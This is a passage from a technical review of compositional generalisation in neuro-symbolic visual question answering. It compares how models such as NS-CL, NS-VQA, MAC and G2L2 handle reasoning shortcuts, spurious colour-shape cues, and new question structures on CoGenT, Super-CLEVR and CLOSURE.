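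Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study the harder case in which a model learns both its concepts and its rules. They call the resulting errors joint reasoning shortcuts. In a task about whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule and about 100,000 if it has to learn it.

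Their main example also concerns new combinations. Each training pair is two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can fit all of these pairs by reading each digit as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, and subtracting the second reading from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which isn't a valid answer.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network on such data with different kinds of extra labels. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false classifications:

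| Extra labels | Pairs as in training | Even digit, then odd digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| For the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| For the concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| For both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Results on familiar pairs do not reveal the failure. Labelling every digit is not enough to prevent it, because the model can still learn the wrong rule.

The team also used simplified CLEVR scenes with two to four objects, which a logical formula sorted into three classes. Every model they report scored 0.99 on the classes, but none scored above 0.25 on the concepts. The model that scored best on concepts had the correct formula from the start, so fixed reasoning alone can't explain NS-CL's 99% accuracy on the concepts of ordinary CLEVR. A likely reason for the difference is that NS-CL's 20 questions reveal much more about an image than a single label with three possible values does.

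Bortolotti and colleagues also prove a positive result. Concepts and rules are *identifiable* if every model that fits the training distribution perfectly must have learned the right ones, apart from differences in naming. They show that this is the case under four conditions:

- The image determines the concepts.
- The concepts determine the answer.
- There are no joint shortcuts with all-or-nothing readings.
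- Hedging between two readings that lead to different answers never makes any answer more probable than committing to one of the readings would.

The guarantee requires a perfect fit, and an imperfect fit can leave much larger errors in the concepts than in the answers. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a bound for tasks that apply one network to *k* separate inputs, such as adding *k* digits. The bound assumes only that the answer changes when all *k* inputs share one concept and all change to the same new concept. Misreadings are therefore certain to produce a wrong answer only when the network misreads all *k* inputs in the same way, so the concept error can be as large as roughly the *k*-th root of the answer error. With two inputs, the network could misread about 10% of inputs while getting only 1% of answers wrong.

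### Shortcuts and spurious cues

A network relies on a spurious cue if it uses redness as evidence of a cylinder because all the red objects in training were cylinders. This is a different problem, because the network classifies every training image correctly and fails only when a red cube appears.

In the reasoning shortcuts above, the system misclassifies concepts in the training images, which concept labels on those images would reveal. Such labels can't reveal the network's reliance on colour, because its outputs already match all of them, and more questions about the same images don't help either. Fixing this requires images that break the correlation between colour and shape, or a perception network that cannot use one to classify the other.

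The literature does not always distinguish the two problems. The formal definition in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* covers both, since it compares a system's readings with the true concepts for all combinations, including those absent from training. The paper uses a separate term, "shortcut predictor", for a system that misreads its training images. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) makes a related distinction between shortcuts that satisfy the rules without achieving the intended task and shortcuts that come from biased data.

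Spurious cues are a harder problem for systematic generalisation than reasoning shortcuts, because a system could have none of these shortcuts on its training data and still misclassify every red cube.

### When new combinations are provably safe

Some theorems do guarantee correct descriptions of new scenes. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, consider an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained to reproduce images. An encoder describes the image by a fixed number of vectors, or slots, and a decoder redraws the image from them. The aim is for each slot to hold all the information about exactly one object, even in combinations of objects that never occurred in training. The main conditions are:

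- **Training data.** Each object appears in every state it can take, though not alongside every state of the other objects. The training scenes also leave no gaps, so any scene "between" two of them belongs to the training set.
- **Images.** Each pixel depends on at most one object at a time, and the pixels of one object share information.
- **Decoder.** It draws each slot separately and adds up the results: `image = φ_1(slot 1) + … + φ_K(slot K)`. On the training images, its pixels also depend on only one slot at a time.
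- **Encoder.** It recovers the right slots from the decoder's drawings of new combinations.

The proof starts with the training images, where these conditions force the slots to match the objects. This step extends a theorem by Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. Since the decoder draws each slot without regard to the others, it then also draws new combinations correctly. The encoder has no such property, and may fail on an image that the decoder could have drawn. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore mix slots from two training images, let the decoder draw the result, and train the encoder to recover the mixture:

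`loss = ‖ Encode(Decode(mixed slots)) − mixed slots ‖²`

They tested these ideas on Slot Attention, the network that LORL used to find objects without boxes. The images showed two simple shapes that never overlapped. The scores below measure how well one can predict an object's true properties from its slot, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Version | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
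| Standard Slot Attention | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| With a decoder that adds up separate drawings | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Also trained on mixed slots | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Also with a fixed starting point for the slots | 0.99 | 0.94 |

A separate vector for each object was not enough for reliable generalisation, even in very simple images. Most of the improvement came from training the encoder on new combinations.

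NS-CL meets few of the conditions. Its detector provides a vector for each object, but Mao and colleagues also included whole-image features, which allow an object's description to change with its surroundings. NS-CL has no decoder, so it can't generate images of new combinations to train on, and CLEVR's objects can partly hide one another. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to NS-CL, but the model may still generalise, because the conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary.

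A system that met every condition would still have only part of what question answering requires. The theorem guarantees that a slot contains an object's colour in some form, but a classifier still has to learn which values count as "red", and a parser still has to interpret the question. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary scenes violate their assumptions because objects interact in the image. They add that mixing slots at random could produce implausible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds.

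The most important gap for NS-CL is that the theorem covers new combinations of objects but not new combinations of attributes within an object. It covers a red cube beside a blue sphere when training showed both, but never together. It does not cover a red cube when training showed only red cylinders and blue cubes, because one of the object's possible states is then missing from training. Giving colour and shape their own slots would not fix this, since both affect the same pixels and the theorem allows each pixel to depend on only one slot. CoGenT withholds such pairs of colour and shape from training, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

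## Experiments with new combinations of colours, shapes and objects

The theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues leaves out new pairings of colour and shape within a single object, and these are what CoGenT tests. It uses the same scenes and questions as CLEVR but restricts the colours:

| | Cubes | Cylinders | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | Grey, blue, brown, yellow | Red, green, purple, cyan | Any colour |
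| Split B | Red, green, purple, cyan | Grey, blue, brown, yellow | Any colour |

Models train on 70,000 images and 700,000 questions from split A, then answer questions about new images from both splits. Every colour and shape occurs in training, so a model that does well on split A but badly on split B has failed to generalise to new combinations of them.

A network can classify every shape in split A by checking whether the object is a sphere and, if it isn't, using its colour. On split B, the same rule classifies every sphere correctly and every cube and cylinder incorrectly.

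### Where NS-VQA goes wrong

NS-VQA separates perception from reasoning more completely than the other models that Yi and colleagues compared, and it did worst on the new pairings:

| Model, trained on split A only | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| TbD | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| IEP | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| Stacked attention (an older neural model) | 80.3% | 68.7% |
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% |

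Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the network that recognises attributes, which had learned to classify shape by colour. They confirmed this by changing only the image parser:

| Version of NS-VQA | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Shape network sees greyscale images | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Image parser trained on ordinary CLEVR | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The last version had seen red cubes, so its score is not evidence that its perception generalises. But its question parser had trained only on split A, and the whole system's error rate on split B was just 0.3%. The parser and executor can therefore account for very little of the standard version's 36% error rate.

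The greyscale version is more impressive because it had no images from split B. It works because the designers knew that shape doesn't depend on colour and could withhold colour from the shape network alone. FiLM uses the same image features for every question, so it has no equivalent place to make this change.

NS-VQA's perception module was not systematic, even though it output a list of attributes. In the version for ordinary CLEVR, the object detector sorts objects into 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour, such as "blue rubber cube". Sixteen of those classes would have no examples in split A. A second network then recognises the attributes of each detected object, and Yi and colleagues found the colour bias in this network.

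The colour and shape pairings used in training don't explain why NS-VQA lost more accuracy than FiLM on CoGenT, because both models trained on the same pairings. One possible reason is that NS-VQA assigns each object a shape before it processes the question, so a single misread cube affects every answer that depends on its shape. Its image parser also learned from only 4,000 images, compared with 70,000 for FiLM. Because of these differences, comparing the two models on CoGenT is a poor way to measure the effect of separating perception from reasoning. Experiments that vary only the degree of modularity, such as those in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), measure that effect better.

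### Repairing the error

Yi and colleagues also compared how well the models recovered after some further training on split B:

| Model | Further training data | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from B | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| IEP | The same | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| FiLM | The same | 81.1% | 96.9% |
| TbD | The same | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| NS-VQA | 1,000 labelled images from B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
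| NS-VQA | 4,000 labelled images from A and 1,000 from B | 99.6% | 99.0% |

When NS-VQA trained further on split B alone, its scores on the two splits almost exactly swapped. It had evidently replaced one rule linking colour to shape with the opposite rule. FiLM and IEP also lost accuracy on split A, but less than NS-VQA did. When the training images came from both splits, colour no longer predicted shape reliably, and NS-VQA did well on both.

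Separation did not prevent the failure, but it made the cause easy to find and fix. NS-VQA needed a third as many new images as the other models and no new questions, because only the attribute network had to change. However, it needed a label for every object in those images, which the other models did not. TbD also did well on both splits after further training, so complete separation isn't necessary to fix the failure.

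### Purely neural models on CoGenT

MDETR, the purely neural model that tied with LEFT on CoGenT in the NeSyCoCo comparison, is a detector that learns to find the objects a text mentions. Kamath, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *MDETR*, reported 99.8% accuracy on split A and 76.7% on split B. On questions about shape, its accuracy fell from 99.98% to 34.68%, which they attribute to a spurious link between shape and colour. A model that recognised spheres but used colour to tell cubes from cylinders would score about 33% if the three shapes were equally common as answers. MDETR therefore failed almost completely to recognise cubes and cylinders in their new colours, despite its overall score of 76.7%.

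Other neural models have done better. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, compared several of them with their own model, DEAL:

| Model | Approach | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | Pretraining on images and text | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| LR-Capsule | Grammatical analysis of the question | 98.1% | 85.6% |
| LexSym | Extra training examples | Not given | 85.9% |
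| LXMERT | Pretraining on images and text | 99.1% | 86.7% |
| DEAL | Mixing features during training | 99.2% | 88.2% |

LexSym, the method in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (2022), generates extra examples from symmetries between words. Grammatical structure had already helped the model in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), which scored 83.5% on split B.

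DEAL represents each object by five vectors, which should each come to stand for one property. During training, it keeps one vector and replaces the rest with vectors from other examples. A decoder turns the mixture back into the network's input format, the encoder processes it again, and a loss penalises any change in the vector that DEAL kept:

`loss = ‖ new z_i − original z_i ‖²`

If the vector for shape also depended on colour, it would change when the colour did, and the loss would penalise that change. This resembles how Wiedemer and colleagues trained an encoder on mixed slots, except that it applies to the properties of one object. DEAL also swaps vectors between two examples and requires the output to move a corresponding distance from one example's output towards the other's.

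Du and colleagues list DEAL as needing no additional help, although it uses a pretrained object detector and a pretrained language network. The detector may already have learned to tell shapes apart regardless of colour. DEAL still makes more than ten times as many errors on split B as on split A. It beats the standard NS-VQA by 24 points but remains 10 points behind the greyscale version, which relied on attribute labels and on its designer knowing which information to hide.

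The size of the problem also depends on the task. In *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019), models had to find the object that a phrase describes. On CoGenT, models that drew a box around the object did almost equally well on both splits, but the gap was larger for models that had to mark its exact outline. Finding an object may be easier than naming its shape, since its colour and position are often enough to identify it.

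### How NS-CL reached 98.9%

Mao and colleagues report that NS-CL scored 98.8% on split A and 98.9% on split B. Taken at face value, these scores would be the best evidence that NS-CL generalises to new pairings.

This result required a change in training, however. When NS-CL learned its concepts directly from split A, it classified shapes by colour, as NS-VQA had, and generalised poorly, though Mao and colleagues give no figure for this. They therefore started with pretrained attribute networks, which map an object into the colour space, the shape space and so on, and froze them. They then trained only the concept vectors and the question parser on split A.

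Mao and colleagues attribute the success to NS-CL's separate space for each attribute. But NS-CL also has these spaces when it trains directly on split A and overfits, so they can't be the whole explanation. The pretraining must have contributed something that split A did not provide.

Mao and colleagues do not specify the pretraining data in the paper or its appendices, and neither does the MIT CSAIL project page. The interpretation of NS-CL's 98.9% depends on whether those data included the pairings in split B. If the networks were pretrained on ordinary CLEVR, they would have learned from red cubes that shape doesn't depend on colour. The 98.9% would then be comparable to the 99.7% of NS-VQA with an ordinary image parser, and would show only that the concept vectors and the question parser transfer.

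Pretraining on split A alone would presumably have left the colour bias in the frozen networks. They may instead have been pretrained on different images in which colour and shape were unrelated, which would make the result a real, if assisted, case of generalisation. NS-CL's scores look more like those of a system trained on both kinds of pairing, since it was no less accurate on split B than on split A, whereas the greyscale NS-VQA lost 1.2 points. Unless we know which images were used for pretraining, the result isn't good evidence that NS-CL can recognise pairings it wasn't trained on.

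### Learning a new colour

Mao and colleagues also tested how quickly NS-CL learns a new colour. The models first trained on images without any purple objects, then on 100 images that each contained at least one. All of them used a question parser that had trained on the full CLEVR dataset. On new images with purple objects, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| NS-CL | 93.9% |
| IEP | 89.3% |
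| TbD | 87.8% |

NS-CL's design suits this task because the model mainly needs a vector for "purple", whereas IEP needs a new module for filtering by purple.

But purple is a new part, so this isn't a test of systematic generalisation. The accuracy also covers all questions about the images, including those unrelated to purple. It therefore doesn't show how well each model learned the colour, or whether NS-CL could recognise purple on a shape that had never been purple in the 100 images.

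### Super-CLEVR

CoGenT changes one thing about the data, while *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes four separately: how complicated the images are, how much unnecessary detail the questions contain, how common each concept is, and which colours go with which shapes. It replaces CLEVR's blocks with 21 vehicle models in five categories (cars, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and aeroplanes). Each version of the dataset has 20,000 training images.

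They compared FiLM, MDETR, NS-CL, NS-VQA and P-NSVQA, a new probabilistic version of NS-VQA. Even a simple parser translated the questions into programs with over 99% accuracy, so the differences come mostly from perception and execution.

Standard NS-VQA gives each object its most probable label and discards the alternatives. P-NSVQA keeps the probabilities, as NS-CL does, and multiplies them, as NeSyCoCo does:

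`Filter: out_k = in_k · Pr[object k has the concept]`

Suppose the question is "What colour is the large bus?", and an object scores 0.45 for bus, 0.55 for truck and 0.95 for large (invented values). NS-VQA records the object as a truck, so it finds no bus. P-NSVQA multiplies the scores for bus and large to get 0.43, and can still select the object if every other object scores lower.

Spatial relations use the horizontal or vertical positions of the objects' centres. For "left of object *i*", the formula is:

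`Pr[k is left of i] = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02 · (x_i − x_k + 20)))`

An object 100 units to the left of *i* scores 0.92, and one at the same horizontal position scores 0.60. P-NSVQA counts only objects that score above 0.7, which avoids the inflated counts that soft masks produce. On the standard version of the dataset, these changes raised accuracy from 92.8% to 95.8%.

To measure robustness, Li, Wang and colleagues calculated the relative drop in accuracy, (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is a model's accuracy on the kind of data it trained on and *b* is its accuracy on a different kind. The last column of the first two tables below gives their average drop over several such changes. For changes in unnecessary detail and in pairings of colour and shape, the published averages are twice what the formula gives, but this doesn't affect the order of the models.

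#### More complicated images

The easy images have vehicles in plain colours. In the medium ones, three parts of each vehicle can have their own colours and materials, and the hard ones add textures such as stripes. These are the results for models that trained on easy images:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 60.0% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 4.0% |
| MDETR | 93.4% | 83.3% | 79.7% | 9.8% |
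| NS-CL | 95.1% | 84.5% | 76.9% | 15.6% |
| NS-VQA | 95.2% | 82.0% | 73.1% | 17.5% |
| P-NSVQA | 96.8% | 86.3% | 79.8% | 12.9% |

This is the only change for which the purely neural models had the smallest relative drops. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the simple reasoning steps of the other models process visual information less well. FiLM's stability means little, since it was only 60% accurate on the easy images and its accuracy had less room to fall. MDETR's result is more informative, because it was 3.4 points behind P-NSVQA on the easy images and level with it on the hard ones.

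#### Unnecessary detail in questions

In "What colour is the large bus behind the cyan car?", the words "large" and "behind the cyan car" are unnecessary if there is only one bus. The models below trained on questions with as much of this detail as possible:

| Model | Full detail | Some detail | No unnecessary detail | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 71.5% | 54.8% | 53.5% | 21.3% |
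| MDETR | 90.4% | 70.4% | 66.3% | 19.1% |
| NS-CL | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% | 0.9% |
| NS-VQA | 92.8% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 1.7% |
| P-NSVQA | 95.7% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 0.8% |

This is strong evidence for explicit programs. If "bus" already identifies the object, adding or removing `Filter(large)` doesn't change the result. FiLM and MDETR seem to have learned to rely on extra words such as "large".

Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this test on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. When they removed all the unnecessary detail, scores fell by 14.6 points for MDETR, 2.6 for NS-CL, 7.0 for NS-VQA and 5.8 for P-NSVQA. NS-CL, which started at 56%, overtook MDETR, which started at 62%. NS-VQA and P-NSVQA started at about 40% and remained well behind MDETR.

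#### Rare concepts

The third change concerns how often each shape, colour and material occurs. In the most uneven version, each concept is half as common as the one before, so the rarest of eight colours appears on only one object in 255. Models that trained on this version had the following accuracy on images made up mostly of common concepts, mostly of rare ones, or with the frequencies reversed:

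| Model | Common concepts | Rare concepts | Frequencies reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 61.6% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| MDETR | 87.5% | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| NS-CL | 90.2% | 60.6% | 55.1% |
| NS-VQA | 92.5% | 75.3% | 71.3% |
| P-NSVQA | 95.9% | 82.7% | 79.7% |

Li, Wang and colleagues credit NS-VQA's lead over the other existing models to its separation of reasoning from perception, which prevents biases in the images from mixing with biases in the answers. But NS-CL also separates the two and did no better than MDETR. Soft execution can't explain P-NSVQA's lead over NS-CL either, because NS-CL also computes with probabilities. A more likely explanation is that both versions of NS-VQA learned to recognise attributes from labelled objects, while NS-CL learned from answers, which may provide little information about a rare concept.

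#### New pairings of colour and shape

The fourth change is the closest to CoGenT. Instead of excluding colours outright, Li, Wang and colleagues set the probability of each colour for each of the 21 vehicles. In one version, vehicles of the same category have different typical colours, so a truck and a sedan differ. In the other, a whole category shares its typical colours, and the categories differ from each other. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the version a model trained on, followed by its accuracy on the other one:

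| Model | Trained with colours that vary within categories | Trained with colours that vary between categories |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 60.6% → 57.4% | 60.5% → 56.7% |
| MDETR | 82.5% → 77.4% | 87.2% → 83.9% |
| NS-CL | 87.2% → 81.6% | 88.8% → 84.2% |
| NS-VQA | 90.0% → 89.3% | 92.2% → 90.7% |
| P-NSVQA | 94.5% → 93.5% | 95.6% → 94.8% |

Both versions of NS-VQA lost less than two points, while NS-CL lost about as much as MDETR. Yet in the published averages, NS-VQA has a larger relative drop (11.4%) than FiLM (9.0%) or MDETR (9.5%). Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the purely neural models seem more robust than NS-VQA to this change.

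Nearly all of NS-VQA's average drop comes from training on a third version, in which every colour is equally likely for every vehicle. Its score then fell from 92.8% to about 78% on the other two versions. This is surprising because a model trained equally on all the pairings should work on any selection of them. When trained on the third version and tested on the first, all five models scored within one point of their results when trained on medium images and tested on hard ones. The first two versions may therefore also contain textured vehicles that the third lacks. If so, much of the drop is unrelated to colour and shape.

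NS-VQA lost little accuracy on Super-CLEVR but fell sharply on CoGenT, even though its perception module learned from labelled objects both times. CoGenT's training images show cubes and cylinders in only half the colours for each shape, whereas unusual pairings in Super-CLEVR may occur occasionally during training. The CoGenT results suggest that a few such examples can help considerably, since adding 1,000 images from split B to 4,000 from split A stopped NS-VQA from using colour to classify shape.

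## Experiments with new question structures and larger scenes

CoGenT changes which objects appear in the images but keeps CLEVR's questions. Other experiments put more objects in the scenes, make the questions longer, or move familiar phrases to unfamiliar positions. NS-CL did almost perfectly on one of these tests, while its predecessor NS-VQA failed on large parts of another. The two tests differ mainly in whether the parser had to generalise.

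### More objects and longer programs

Mao and colleagues trained four models on scenes with at most five objects and questions whose programs had a depth below 5. (The report's opening question, with a depth of 5, is already too deep.) They then tested the models on larger scenes, deeper programs, or both:

| Test data | MAC | IEP | TbD | NS-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.3% | 96.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
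| Deeper programs added | Not tested | 92.1% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Larger scenes added | 92.9% | 91.5% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Both added | Not tested | 90.9% | 91.9% | 98.8% |

The parsers did not have to generalise in this test. For the three models that use programs, Mao and colleagues trained the parser on the full set of CLEVR questions, including the deep ones, and then froze it. The test therefore measures perception and execution.

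The result is strong for execution. When only the programs became deeper, TbD lost 4.3 points. Its parser could already handle these questions and the scenes were no larger, so the loss must come mostly from its modules, which had only worked in short chains. Learned modules add this extra source of error to the inequality for wrong answers. NS-CL lost no points because its operations are fixed code.

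NS-CL also lost almost no accuracy on larger scenes. It classifies objects one at a time, so a scene with ten objects only requires more classifications of the same kind. Its object detector may also have helped. If the detector's training images contained up to ten objects, as ordinary CLEVR images do, it had already been trained on large scenes.

Mao and colleagues removed questions that count more than six objects because the other models can't count sets of arbitrary size, which made the comparison easier for those models. They left MAC out of the tests with deeper programs, arguing that a model without explicit programs cannot easily generalise to them, although the tests should have measured whether it can. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu present the experiment again in their 2025 overview as a test of compositional generalisation, but it tests this only for the executor, not for the whole system.

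### Using the concepts for captions

Mao and colleagues also tested whether NS-CL's concepts work outside question answering by having it decide whether a caption such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" is true of an image. They kept the perception module unchanged and trained only a new parser, which translates captions into a small new DSL.

The new DSL was necessary because `Relate` takes a single object. If the scene has two cylinders, the question "Is there a box right of the cylinder?" is ambiguous, but a caption describing the same relation is true if any box is to the right of any cylinder. NS-CL judged 97.0% of the captions correctly, compared with 68.9% for a purely neural model trained on the task.

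IEP and TbD could run only on captions that are unambiguous in CLEVR's DSL. On these, TbD scored 97.0%, NS-CL 96.9% and IEP 95.5%, so where TbD's existing modules were enough, its concepts transferred as well as NS-CL's. NS-CL's advantage is that a designer can add an operation without retraining perception, whereas TbD would need a new trained module.

### CLOSURE

In CLOSURE, the images are ordinary CLEVR images and only the questions are new. Bahdanau and colleagues built it around "matching" phrases, such as "the same size as the brown cube", which CLEVR uses only in certain positions. For example, CLEVR joins two phrases with "and" only when both are about position, as in "left of the ball and in front of the block". Bahdanau and colleagues replaced spatial phrases with matching ones wherever the result was a sensible question that CLEVR could never have produced. This gave seven families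 of questions:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial inside matching | Is there a cube that is the same size as the ball left of the red block? |
| Matching inside spatial | Is there a cube behind the ball that is the same size as the red block? |
| Comparison | There is another cube that is the same size as the ball; is it the same colour as the cylinder? |
| Comparison, with spatial | There is another cube that is the same size as the ball; is it the same colour as the cylinder behind the red block? |
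| "And" | What colour is the cube that is left of the ball and is the same size as the cylinder? |
| "Or" | How many things are balls or cubes that are the same colour as the cylinder? |
| "Or", with spatial | How many things are balls behind the red block or cubes that are the same colour as the cylinder? |

The test set has 3,600 questions from each family. The models trained on ordinary CLEVR and had the following average accuracy over several runs:

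| Family | Guessing | NS-VQA | MAC | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial inside matching | 50% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Matching inside spatial | 50% | 97.3% | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Comparison | 50% | 96.1% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| Comparison, with spatial | 50% | 95.4% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| "And" | 36% | 33.3% | 63.7% | 41.4% |
| "Or" | 33% | 69.5% | 75.2% | 34.4% |
| "Or", with spatial | 33% | 50.4% | 70.4% | 35.2% |

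(The figures for guessing assume that yes and no are equally common and that the "and" questions ask about each attribute equally often. The "or" questions have only three possible answers, which are equally likely.)

NS-VQA answered 100% of ordinary CLEVR questions correctly but did no better than guessing on CLOSURE's "and" questions. The parser was the only learned part of the system in this experiment, so the errors on CLOSURE were parsing errors. A shortage of training programs can't explain them, because the parser had trained on all 700,000 CLEVR programs, far more than the 270 that Yi and colleagues used.

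The purely neural models had different weaknesses. FiLM was close to guessing on both "or" families, and MAC was only about 15 points above guessing on comparisons, where NS-VQA did well. Overall, NS-VQA averaged 77%, MAC 74% and FiLM 57%. Newer neural designs do not necessarily do better. *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022) reports averages of 57.4% for a standard Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and 53.3% for MDETR.

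Results for the same model also varied widely. NS-VQA's score on "or" questions had a standard deviation of 28 points between runs, even though all runs used the same training data. Training on ordinary CLEVR questions evidently doesn't determine how a parser will handle the new ones, so its behaviour on them depends on chance. MAC's results also differed between versions of its code. The original version scored 57.8% on "or" questions, below NS-VQA, while the version in the table scored 75.2%. On "and" questions, both versions beat NS-VQA by at least 30 points.

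### Repair with a few examples

Bahdanau and colleagues then added 36 examples from each family to the training set, repeating each one 300 times so that the models would not ignore them. NS-VQA trained either with the correct programs for these examples or with only the answers, in which case it had to use REINFORCE to search for programs. MAC, which doesn't use programs, trained on the answers.

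| Family | NS-VQA, programs given | NS-VQA, answers only | MAC, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial inside matching | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Matching inside spatial | 100% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| Comparison | 100% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Comparison, with spatial | 100% | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| "And" | 100% | 51.2% | 93.0% |
| "Or" | 100% | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| "Or", with spatial | 100% | 99.5% | 88.4% |

NS-VQA needed very few examples because it already had every operation and only had to learn a new way to combine them. MAC improved on almost every question family but was usually still less accurate than on similar CLEVR questions.

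The "and" questions are the exception. REINFORCE can only reward programs that the parser samples, and Bahdanau and colleagues found that the parser gave the correct programs for these questions such a low probability that it never sampled them. MAC doesn't have this problem because gradient descent always gives it some direction in which to improve.

NS-CL's own search might not solve this problem. It would find the correct program, but it gives more weight to programs that are already probable, so one to which the parser assigns a probability near zero would have almost no influence.

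### Why the two tests disagree

NS-CL's test and CLOSURE measure different sources of wrong answers. Mao and colleagues gave the parser every kind of question in advance, which made wrong programs rare, and found that perception and execution generalised to larger scenes and longer programs. Bahdanau and colleagues used a version of NS-VQA with no perception errors and found that the parser often produced wrong programs for CLOSURE's new question structures. A system can therefore fail on new questions even if its executor generalises perfectly.

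However, Bahdanau and colleagues did not test NS-CL, whose parser differs from NS-VQA's. NS-CL's parser replaces concept words with placeholders and builds programs as trees, while NS-VQA's writes them as sequences. Trees might have generalised better, and experiments with a later model tested this directly.

### A parser with a built-in grammar

*Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* introduces G2L2, which keeps NS-CL's style of execution but replaces the parser. Instead of translating the whole question at once, G2L2 learns an entry for each word and combines the entries by a few fixed rules of grammar. An entry consists of a small program and a type, which specifies what the word can combine with:

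| Word or phrase | Combines with | Result | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube | nothing | object set | `filter(scene(), CUBE)` |
| shiny | an object set after it | object set | `filter(x, SHINY)` |
| right of | an object set on each side | object set | `relate(x, y, RIGHT)` |
| how many | an object set after it | number | `count(x)` |

"Shiny cube" and "shiny cube right of the sphere" both have the type "object set", so "how many" can combine with either. The parser doesn't need training examples of "how many" with a long phrase, because the same rule applies to phrases of any length.

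G2L2 has to learn which entry belongs to which word. It starts with ten candidates for each word, so a question of 20 words has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. G2L2 therefore averages the results of competing interpretations as soon as a phrase can be evaluated.

Mao, Shi and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. Suppose the first word of a phrase means 1, and each of the next two words is equally likely to mean "add 1" or "multiply by 3". The phrase has four possible values, 3, 4, 6 and 9, which average 5.5. G2L2 first averages the two possible values of the first two words, 2 and 3, to get 2.5. It then needs only two more calculations, 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 and 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, which also average 5.5. With this method, the number of calculations grows with roughly the cube of the question's length instead of exponentially. For questions about images, G2L2 averages masks over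 the objects in the same way.

Mao, Shi and colleagues compared G2L2 with four other models on questions that were longer or deeper than those in training. In the first three tests, training included the word "purple", the word "right" or counting only in short questions. In the last test, training questions located their target through at most one other object, and test questions through two:

| Model | "Purple" | "Right of" | Counting | Depth |
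|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 97.1% | 90.9% | 54.9% | 77.4% |
| TbD | 89.6% | 49.9% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| NS-VQA | 95.5% | 99.8% | 81.8% | 50.5% |
| NS-CL | 98.0% | 99.0% | 18.9% | 81.6% |
| G2L2 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 98.5% |

"Purple" is easy for NS-CL, as one would expect, because its placeholders make purple look the same as any other colour. The counting test is much harder. All the necessary phrases occur in training, but a long description never appears after "how many". For a question about the number of spheres right of the cube, NS-CL's parser sometimes produced:

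`Count(Filter(cube, Relate(right, Filter(cube, Scene))))`

The outer `Filter` should select spheres. The program has the right shape but the wrong concept, so the executor correctly counts the wrong objects.

NS-CL scored 81.6% on deeper questions, compared with 98.9% on deeper programs in an earlier test where its parser could already produce them. The two tests define depth differently, but most of the gap probably comes from the parser. Even 81.6% overstates the parser's accuracy, because a program that omits a step can still lead to the right answer if its last `Filter` is correct. NS-VQA's parser produced the correct program for only 1.7% of these questions, and some of its programs were invalid. NS-CL's parser at least avoided invalid programs by building them as trees.

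The results of Mao, Shi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that models with separate concepts and explicit reasoning consistently generalise better than MAC and TbD. NS-CL scored 36 points below MAC on counting, and NS-VQA scored 27 points below MAC on depth. Only G2L2, which also builds structure into the parser, was reliable on all four tests.

G2L2 did equally well on SCAN, a text-only test in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. It scored 100% on commands that required longer series than any in training, compared with 15% for a standard sequence network and 2% for a Transformer. About a quarter of G2L2's training runs learned a wrong entry for some word, but these were easy to discard because they also made errors on the training data.

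These results cover only 208 of CLEVR's 425 question templates, because G2L2 assumes that each word has only one meaning. Mao, Shi and colleagues removed every template containing "same", a word that all seven CLOSURE families need, and had to add a special rule for "or". The results therefore don't show that G2L2 would solve CLOSURE.

### Less drastic changes to training

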